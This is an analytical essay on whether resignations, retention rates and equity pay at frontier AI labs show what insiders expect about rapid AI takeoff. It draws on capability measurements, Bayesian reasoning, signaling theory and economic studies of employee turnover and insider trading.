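# Whether staff moves and pay at AI labs reveal what insiders expect about takeoff

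## What takeoff means and what outsiders can see of AI labs

A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Some employees of these frontier labs work with unreleased models and read unpublished research results. Outsiders therefore watch who resigns, who moves to a rival, who holds on to shares and what a lab will pay to keep somebody, and try to infer what insiders expect. They usually ask something like whether insiders would quit if they thought AI was about to leap ahead, and whether labs would then pay so much to keep them.

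We can't infer much about what insiders expect from resignations or pay at AI labs until we know what kind of leap in AI people have in mind. A resignation looks like evidence against a coming leap, since few researchers would want to miss it, while a very large pay package looks like evidence for one, since the employer must think the next few years matter a great deal.

### Takeoff, short timelines and commercial success

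Takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do much of the work of improving the next generation of systems, which then improve the generation after that.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. A better model supplies more research labour. That labour adds to total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. More effort produces a better model, which restarts the loop. Any step can be weak. For example, if experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with ten times the labour and the same chips may go only a little faster. An intelligence explosion, as Davidson uses the term, requires the loop to speed up over time even if computing power stays fixed.

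Expecting short timelines is different from expecting a fast takeoff, because timelines are only about when a capability arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. Davidson, working from the same recent evidence, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an explosion, which he thinks "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster. A researcher can therefore consistently expect full automation next year without an explosion, or expect automation to take decades and then cause one.

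Commercial success is also distinct from takeoff, because a lab can make its shareholders rich by selling good coding tools whether or not research speeds up. An engineer who turns down a rival's offer because her current lab's shares look likely to triple is acting on a belief about revenue and the stock market, which need not involve takeoff. Takeoff might even make the shares worthless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that RSI on such a schedule would likely kill everyone.

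### Capability in late 2026

Claims about what AI can do go out of date within months, so it helps to have reference points. The most widely used come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

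The result measures the difficulty of tasks. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The people used for comparison are also closer to new hires or freelancers than to somebody who already knows the project.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives figures for two of Anthropic's models in the months between.

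| METR's figure from | Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | about 1 hour | Kinniment and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

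These numbers are rougher than they look. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes a little under five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is somewhat slower than the headline rate. But METR added much longer tasks for the November update, so the two ends of the series are not strictly comparable. The numbers are also hard to forecast. In January 2026 Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March thought that guess much too conservative, but the November figure was close to it.

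The horizons also describe tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse on other tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, so some gap is expected, but even the smaller of these two is large.

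AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the working day of a researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

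- Capability grows through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the whole.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
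- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months at the new pace the figure is more like 10.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The speed-up conflicts with Hong's result less than it seems to, because a model can multiply what a researcher gets done in a day and still be unable to do the researcher's job.

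### What insiders can see, and for how long

METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the access covered measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. This is a reasonable list of what an insider might know and an outsider would not, although few employees can see all of it, and someone in sales may see hardly any.

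Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This matters because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. Adding the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 and makes that argument hard to defend.

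Insiders have more evidence about takeoff than outsiders, but their advantage is limited, and they are still far from knowing whether takeoff is coming. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so an attentive outsider had a good part of the answer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

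Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report on February and March 2026 that allows a rough estimate of how long the advantage lasts. The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR judged that the labs' internal models were likely at 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, the figures were about 1.5 hours and 3 to 4 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the first gap equals at least six weeks of progress and the second between three and a half and five months. The error bars on the underlying numbers are very wide, so the estimate can't be much more precise than "a few months".

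Insiders keep their advantage after a model is released, because by then the lab often has a better one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a week in 2026 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday and by the following Tuesday had revealed a stronger, unreleased model that had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But insiders are always only a few months ahead. Deciding whether to change jobs or turn down a large share grant involves thinking years ahead, and insiders have to extrapolate that far much as everyone else does.

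### How labs pay their staff

Frontier labs pay employees in salary, bonuses and equity, which tie them to the company to very different degrees. Salary pays for time already worked. A bonus is a lump sum, perhaps for signing or for a good year, and employees who leave early must sometimes return it. Equity comes as shares or rights to receive them, and for senior researchers it can be worth far more than the salary.

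Employees come to own promised shares over time, on a vesting schedule. Under a common four-year schedule in the technology industry, a quarter of the shares vest at the end of the first year and the rest vest in regular instalments. A researcher with an $8 million grant on this schedule who leaves after eleven months gets none of it. If the researcher leaves after two years and the share price has not moved, they keep $4 million and forfeit the rest. A retention offer is extra pay to keep an employee, often made in response to a rival's bid. It may be cash or new shares with their own vesting schedule, so offers with the same headline figure can have quite different terms.

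Staff who own shares may also be unable to sell them. Staff at Google and Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market, within company rules on timing. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell shares at a set price, often only up to a limit. They can also sell once the company is listed on a stock exchange, though they commonly have to hold their shares for some months first. Anthropic had gone public by 20 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

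The prospect of a stock market listing can lead people to change jobs whatever they think about takeoff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported, while both companies were still private, that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible listing. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had voiced concern about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

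### The expectation reading and the competition reading

On the expectation reading, staff moves and pay reveal what insiders believe about near-term takeoff. On this reading, staff who have seen the next model respond by staying close to the work, or by leaving because it frightens them. Employers offer such high pay because they think the next few years will decide who leads, and perhaps much more.

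On the competition reading, ordinary rivalry for scarce staff produces the same moves and pay. Very few people can do this work, several rich companies want to hire them, and each offer gives the other companies a reason to match it. People in such demand change jobs often, for money but also for computing power, influence over what gets built, or the chance to work with a particular colleague.

Some motives are consistent with both ordinary bargaining and an expectation of takeoff. Axios found researchers who think they have limited time to earn a premium for their skills, because AI may eventually do more of the work of building AI. A researcher who thinks this has good reason to take the highest offer now, which from outside looks like ordinary bargaining in a tight labour market. This belief does concern AI automating AI research, but it is about the researcher's own wages and would make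 sense even if automation came gradually and no takeoff followed.

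## The inference from behaviour to belief, step by step

When three prominent people left OpenAI in August 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that their departures would be "inconceivable" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were close. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Futurism's *Empty Promises* quotes both Marcus and the developer Benjamin de Kraker, who asked why prominent people kept leaving if OpenAI was on the verge of AGI. But according to The Decoder, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, thought the people leaving that year shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it.

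Marcus and Kokotajlo drew opposite conclusions, but both treated departures as a clue to what insiders could see coming. The expectation reading does the same for takeoff, and it needs five premises:

1. Insiders have relevant information that outsiders lack.
2. That information shapes what they believe about takeoff.
3. Those beliefs change what they do.
4. Other motives do not produce the same behaviour equally often.
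5. Outsiders observe the behaviour without heavy selection, so that what reaches them resembles what actually happens.

If any of these steps fails completely, outsiders can learn nothing about takeoff from staff moves. More often, each step partly holds, and the evidence gets weaker at each one.

### Information and belief

The main objection to the first premise is that insiders are only a few months ahead of outsiders, and labs disclose some of what they know. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Outsiders therefore knew about the training run within two weeks of its start, although only insiders could see how it was going.

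Private information sometimes shapes what insiders believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), reports that he told *New York Magazine* the work at first felt much like other mathematical research. He said that before he left, he considered what the next round of models would probably be able to do, and it frightened him. His fear still rested on a forecast, because Anthropic had not yet trained those models.

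Other insiders seem to have held their beliefs before they joined. The magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who left for different reasons, including military contracts and a feeling that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. On 不懂经's reading, these people had known about the dangers all along, and even joined because of them, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Someone who resigns for that reason may still expect the same of AI as when they joined.

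People without access to a lab's secrets can reach similar beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ, but the survey respondents gave their estimates without having seen any 2026 models.

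Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff could be more concerned because they see more inside the company. But they also tend to have joined earlier, and when Anthropic was small it may have attracted people who were already more worried.

### One belief, several actions

An expectation of takeoff can lead one researcher to leave a lab and another to stay at the same one. Coxon resigned because he thought the labs were racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said about the danger, but stayed. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which let them raise the alarm and keep their jobs. One reason worried people stay at Anthropic, according to Coxon,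 is that they think no rival would act as responsibly, so they want Anthropic to reach self-improving AI first.

The economist Charles Manski studied the same difficulty in a much simpler setting. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Say there is $100 to divide:

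- A selfish proposer who thinks that even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of success will offer $25.
- A selfish proposer who thinks that an offer of nothing is bound to fail, and that only half is sure to succeed, will offer $50.
- A fair-minded proposer with those same expectations will also offer $50.

Four of the six types offer exactly half. Someone who sees only the offer can't tell whether the proposer was being generous or cautious.

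A resignation depends on what a researcher expects and what they want. A researcher who expects takeoff will stay if they want to take part in it and leave if they don't. A colleague who expects nothing unusual will also leave if they want more money. Manski advises economists to ask people for their expectations, as probabilities, instead of deducing them from choices. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction, not takeoff, but nobody could have deduced it from the fact that he still works at Anthropic.

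### How far one departure should move an observer

People leave AI labs for many reasons that have nothing to do with takeoff. Current and former Google DeepMind employees cited cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, falling morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). When staff left the startup Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise".

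A single departure can have several plausible explanations. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, said when she left in mid-2026 that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later, as Axios recounts, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Her health, the more focused role and an interest in recursive self-improvement could each have been the main reason.

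Departures can still be evidence when people have other motives for leaving. How much evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable a departure is if insiders expect takeoff than if they don't. The statisticians Kass and Raftery (1995) give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds express an observer's opinion before hearing of the departure, and the posterior odds express the opinion they should hold afterwards. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

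Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that insiders at some lab expect takeoff within two years, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then a senior researcher leaves. The observer thinks the probability of such a departure was 0.5 if insiders expect takeoff, since some people would stay to take part, and 0.6 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. The departure, even if widely reported, lowers the observer's estimate by only about three percentage points.

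If the departure had been five times as probable with the expectation as without it, the odds would have risen to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.5 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.005 and 0.001. Kass and Raftery describe a ratio between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 as positive evidence, and one between 20 and 150 as strong. A ratio of 5 is therefore near the low end of positive evidence. The ratio of 0.83 is equivalent to 1.2 against the expectation, which falls in the lowest band.

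Marcus's "inconceivable" implies a far more extreme ratio. If a departure has a probability of 0.01 when AGI is close and 0.6 when it isn't, seeing one lowers an observer's probability that AGI is close from 20% to about 0.4%. But 0.01 looks much too low, because someone who thinks AGI is close and their employer is unready has a reason to leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 OpenAI employees working on AGI safety were left by August 2024. He explained the exits as people "individually giving up". They might have done that at a company turning towards products whatever they thought about timing, so the exits are not clear evidence for his side either. Marcus also predicted that valuations would fall, but two years later OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list at more than $1 trillion.

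### Acts that cost something

An observer can get a ratio of 5 or more only from acts that people without the belief would seldom perform. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act has this property. In his main example, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive they are. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, and each unit of it costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, in money, time and effort.

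Now suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant half as much. Meeting the requirement raises pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for less productive applicants only if the requirement is below 1 unit, and for more productive applicants only if it is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive applicants meet it, and employers can use education to identify them. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

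An act therefore reveals a belief when the sacrifice it requires, whatever its size, would be acceptable to someone who held the belief but too great for someone who lacked it.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Someone who only wanted a different job could have waited two months and kept some shares. Someone trying to talk up Anthropic's value would have had no obvious reason to leave without a stake in it. Giving up the shares is therefore fairly good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. It is weaker evidence about when he expects takeoff, since someone who thinks their work is wrong may want to stop at once even if they expect the danger to be decades away. He also still held shares in OpenAI, so he could probably bear the loss more easily than a colleague with no other holdings.

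An employee's beliefs about takeoff change what their unvested shares are worth to them. Somebody who expects takeoff to kill everyone, or to make money useless, loses little by giving up the shares. Spence's condition then holds, and the forfeit is some evidence that they expect takeoff. But somebody who expects takeoff to make Anthropic the most valuable company in history would lose much more than a sceptic, so forfeiting shares would be a reason to doubt that they hold that belief. An observer therefore has to know what sort of takeoff an employee has in mind to tell whether a forfeit is evidence for or against their expecting it.

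Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested, so that leaving cost them less money. Spence counts psychological costs too, though, and giving up a long-held position can be painful. Spence also notes that people can signal without thinking of it as signalling. An employee who quietly turns down a rival's offer isn't addressing an audience and has no reason to pretend, so the refusal is good evidence if outsiders hear of it.

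### From what insiders believe to what is true

The calculations above concern what insiders believe. Most outsiders want to know whether takeoff is really coming, and insiders can be wrong about that.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some act has a probability of 0.5 if an insider expects takeoff soon and 0.1 if the insider doesn't. As evidence about the belief, its likelihood ratio is 5. Suppose also that insiders are useful but unreliable forecasters, so that an insider has a 0.6 chance of holding the belief if takeoff really is near and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. The act can then come about in two ways, with the belief or without it:

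- If takeoff is near, the probability of the act is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- If takeoff is not near, it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The likelihood ratio for takeoff itself is 0.34/0.22, or about 1.5. An observer who started with a 20% chance that takeoff is near would end at about 28%. The same observer's confidence that the insider expects takeoff would rise from 36% to 74%, so the observer would learn much more about the insider's beliefs than about whether takeoff is near.

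Better evidence about behaviour would not help much. Even if the act revealed the belief perfectly, the ratio on takeoff would be 0.6/0.3, or 2, which is still in the range that Kass and Raftery consider barely worth mentioning. Only better forecasting by insiders could raise it further. In other fields, researchers have studied how well employees' choices forecast outcomes.

The loss would occur with other numbers too. Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that evidence supports the far end of such a chain less than it supports the middle, provided that the middle "screens off" the evidence. For a lab, this condition means that once an observer knows what the insider believes, the act adds no further evidence about takeoff. The condition could fail if managers who saw takeoff coming raised everyone's pay, and staff stayed for the money without knowing the reason for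 the raise. Their staying would then be connected with takeoff through the managers' beliefs, which an observer who looked only at the employees' beliefs would miss.

### What reaches outsiders

Coxon's post announcing his resignation had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). The great majority of his colleagues kept working and made no news. Staying is more common than leaving. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) put Anthropic's retention rate at 80%, and Fortune (2025) gives 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Fortune explains that these rates cover employees hired over the previous two years. If observers take departures as evidence in one direction, they should take staying as evidence in the other, even though it is rarely reported.

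Journalists also report departures selectively. A resignation with a warning makes a better story than a move for higher pay, and a headline can imply a motive the person never gave. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, among researchers raising concerns about AI companies. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but did not specify why he was leaving. The amount of coverage is not much of a guide either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had given versions of Coxon's warning before and got much less response.

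A single dramatic resignation is even less informative because the industry is so large. Zeki, a British data company whose figures Nolan reports, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning if insiders widely expect takeoff, and a 1 in 20,000 chance if they don't. (These chances are also invented, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent.) There would be about ten such resignations a year in the first case and about one in the second. But the chance of at least one is nearly 100% in the first case and about 65% in the second, a ratio of only 1.5. An observer who hears of one viral resignation and doesn't count the others therefore misses most of the evidence.

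The number of hires per leaver can also mislead as a measure of how keen people are to stay, because it depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Zeki reports that in 2025 this ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, while DeepMind's had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. If two labs each lose a fifth of their staff in a year, one that doubles in size must make six hires for every leaver, while one that grows by a fifth must make two. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by about 27%, so a good part of the gap between their ratios may be due to growth rather than to how many people want to leave.

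## How well employees' choices have revealed hidden information in other fields

Employees' choices predict how their companies will perform, but only slightly and only a few months ahead. Economists can test this because a company's profits and share price become public soon after its employees make their choices. These tests help show whether insiders know something outsiders don't and whether they act on it, both of which the expectation reading assumes.

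### Staff movement and company performance

Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, collected the LinkedIn profiles of just over a million people who had worked at large American listed companies between 1985 and 2016. They calculated each company's monthly net outflow, which is the number of people who left minus the number who joined, divided by the number already there. Buying shares each month in the quarter of companies with the lowest net outflow and betting against the quarter with the highest would have earned 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year, after adjusting for standard measures of risk.

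The companies losing staff were not in crisis, as their shares still returned about 1.5% a month before the adjustment, against 1.8% for the companies keeping or gaining staff. The forecast's predictive power faded within about three months and was strongest for companies in the first three years after a stock market listing.

Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did. Moves by engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns, while moves by finance staff, office administrators and consultants did not. Net departures also predicted higher operating expenses in the next quarter but no change in revenue, so Agrawal and colleagues think people close to production notice costs rising.

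Agrawal and colleagues asked people in their sample why they had left. As a reason for leaving, the employer's future prospects received an average rating of 4.39 out of 5, against 3.62 for personal circumstances. But only about 16% of the people they contacted replied, and some may have blamed the company's prospects because that was easier to tell a stranger than the real reason. A CV also doesn't show whether somebody quit or lost the job. If managers who foresaw trouble were cutting staff, the departures would reflect the managers' information rather than the employees'. Agrawal and colleagues found that executives' own share trades did not correspond to staff movement, which is some evidence against this, but an executive can cut jobs without selling shares.

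In *Employee turnover and firm performance*, Li, Lourie and colleagues also used online profiles, but compared them with company accounts. Higher turnover was followed by a lower return on assets and slower sales growth the next quarter, especially at small and young companies.

Neither study proves that the leavers knew anything, because losing staff can damage a company. Li and colleagues found a stronger link where the local labour market was tight and where the company was trying to replace the people it had lost, which would be expected if departures do harm. Agrawal and colleagues found slightly stronger results where replacements should have been easier to find, but they judged this by each state's share of all unemployed Americans, which mostly reflects the state's population. A lab that loses its best researchers may likewise fall behind because they left, whatever they believed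 about AI.

Across companies in general, turnover is a poor predictor of profits. Julie Hancock and colleagues pooled 48 samples in their *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*. The business magazine CFO gives the correlation they found between turnover and profits as −0.03, so turnover explains about 0.1% of the variation in profits. If both are normally distributed, about 51% of companies with below-average profits have above-average turnover, compared with about 49% of companies with above-average profits, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Even the strongest link with performance that the magazine reports, a correlation of −0.12 with quality and safety, gives a ratio of only about 1.2.

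### Buying and selling shares

Legally, a company's insiders are its senior managers, directors and very large shareholders, who must report their trades in its shares. Lakonishok and Lee, in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, studied just over a million such trades in American companies from 1975 to 1995. Companies whose managers had mostly bought over six months outperformed those whose managers had mostly sold by 7.8% over the following year. The gap fell to 4.8% after allowing for insiders' tendency to buy small and cheaply valued companies, which did well in that period anyway. In a further test that also allowed for past returns, companies where managers only bought beat those where they only sold by about 1.5%, which could easily be chance.

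Lakonishok and Lee then looked for stronger signals, which they defined as at least three managers trading large sums almost entirely in one direction. The table gives the extra return over the next year, in percentage points.

| Size of company | After strong buying | After strong selling |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 | 1.09 |
| Medium | 3.34 | 0.95 |
| Large | 1.32 | 2.10 |
| All | 4.82 | 2.81 |

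The figures in the last column don't show that heavy selling is a warning. They would be negative if it were, but all are positive, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Buying does predict higher returns, but mainly at small companies.

Lakonishok and Lee argue that insiders have many reasons to sell but one main reason to buy, which is to make money. Managers in the sample sold about $8 billion of shares a year and bought $1.7 billion. Many had received shares as pay and wanted to spread their risk, so the few sales prompted by bad news were hard to distinguish from routine ones. Employees at AI labs also often sell shares to spread their risk.

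Getting out can still be informative, since departures forecast returns better than arrivals do. In the trading study, the same sort of people buy and sell, so purchases and sales differ mainly in motive, whereas people who leave a job have worked inside the company and those who join have not. *What Do Employees Know?*, a study of employees' opinions on a social media platform about their companies' outlook, found that these opinions predicted bad news more strongly than good. It suggests that employees have more reason to look out for bad news.

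The research supports reading an unusual run of departures as a sign of trouble at the employer over the next few months. A lab can be in such trouble whether or not takeoff is near, which makes it hard to learn about takeoff from departures.

### Employees' optimism about their own company

Employees can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Employees traded contracts that paid out according to a later outcome, such as whether a project finished on time, so the price of a yes-or-no contract works as an estimate of the outcome's probability.

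Companies' internal prediction markets often did well. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the company's experts, although a gap that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. Google had missed its goal of hiring a particular senior executive for six quarters, and employees bet heavily that it would miss again. An executive told a company meeting he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and Google changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter.

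But Google's employees overpriced outcomes that were good for Google. The bias was strongest on whether projects would finish on schedule. It was not statistically significant for product quality or demand, and it was reversed for outside news. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially optimistic about it and did not profit from being close to it. Programmers and staff at headquarters tended to bet against the bias and earned higher returns.

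Employees' mood also affected their pricing. On a day when Google's shares rose by 2%, they priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* that such effects last only a day or two, and that many are larger among employees with larger grants of shares and options.

For a lab trying to automate its own research, recursive self-improvement depends partly on whether a project finishes on time. The people closest to a project have the best information about it, but at Google they were also the most inclined to overrate their chances. New hires at Google were more optimistic too. The data company Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. If that is right, at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year. However, most of Google's new hires came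 straight from university, and experienced researchers who move between labs may judge deadlines better.

Employees' optimism can also affect how companies pay them. Options give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and they are a risky form of pay for someone whose salary already depends on the same company. *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (Bergman and Jenter, 2005) examines why so many companies still gave them to ordinary staff, using data on 2,171 listed companies from 1992 to 2003. Grants averaged $21,155 among the fifth of companies whose shares had done best in the previous year, and $7,850 among the fifth whose shares had done worst. Companies with more cash gave more options, which is evidence against the idea that they used options to save money. Bergman and Jenter conclude that employees expected past gains to continue and wanted to be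 paid in options.

Employee optimism alone doesn't make paying in equity worthwhile for a company. Employees who overrate a listed company can take a cash salary and buy its shares, so the employer gains only if it offers something they prefer to ordinary shares, or if the market overprices the shares too. The first condition is easier to meet at a private lab, because most employees can't buy its shares elsewhere. Employees who choose equity over cash may know something about the next model, or they may just have watched the valuation rise. Employers may also offer equity to provide incentives, attract a certain kind of employee or retain staff, three motives that Oyer and Schaefer (2004) consider in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*

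Bergman and Jenter also mention a case that favours the competition reading. During the dot-com boom, leading law firms had to raise junior lawyers' pay steeply to stop them leaving for internet start-ups that offered equity. Optimism about the start-ups drove up pay, but the law firms did not need to share it.

### Two secrets that outsiders worked out

Two outsiders during the early nuclear age drew much bolder conclusions from indirect evidence, and were right.

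In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, and the people who used to write those articles had published nothing new. According to the Linda Hall Library, Flyorov found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Scientific Russia reports that he was recalled from the front in 1943, when Soviet intelligence confirmed that nuclear work was under way in the West.

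Flyorov could recognise the gap in the journals because he knew the field. According to the Nuclear Museum, he co-discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck, in 1940. A general wartime disruption of physics would not obviously explain why one subject had disappeared from journals that were still appearing, and why its leading authors in rival countries had stopped publishing at the same time.

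The economist Armen Alchian, who worked at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, wanted to know which metal the designers of the hydrogen bomb were using. Colleagues with access to the secret would not tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes his own accounts of what he did next. He used a government yearbook to find which companies produced the candidate metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and followed their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America outperformed the others. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it two days later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a lithium-fuelled bomb, Castle Bravo, which remains its largest nuclear explosion.

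The evidence was weaker than Alchian remembered. He recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, collected the prices from newspapers of the time and found a rise of just over 20% between August and the end of 1953. The rise was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, but only at a weaker level if the period for estimating normal returns ended a month earlier. On 30 November, the company reported that revenue per share for the first three quarters was eight times that of the previous year. Investors who anticipated the report could have pushed up the price without knowing anything about bombs, although some of that revenue may have come from the weapons programme. Newhard found a much larger rise of 48% in the three weeks after Castle Bravo, but this came too late to have helped Alchian.

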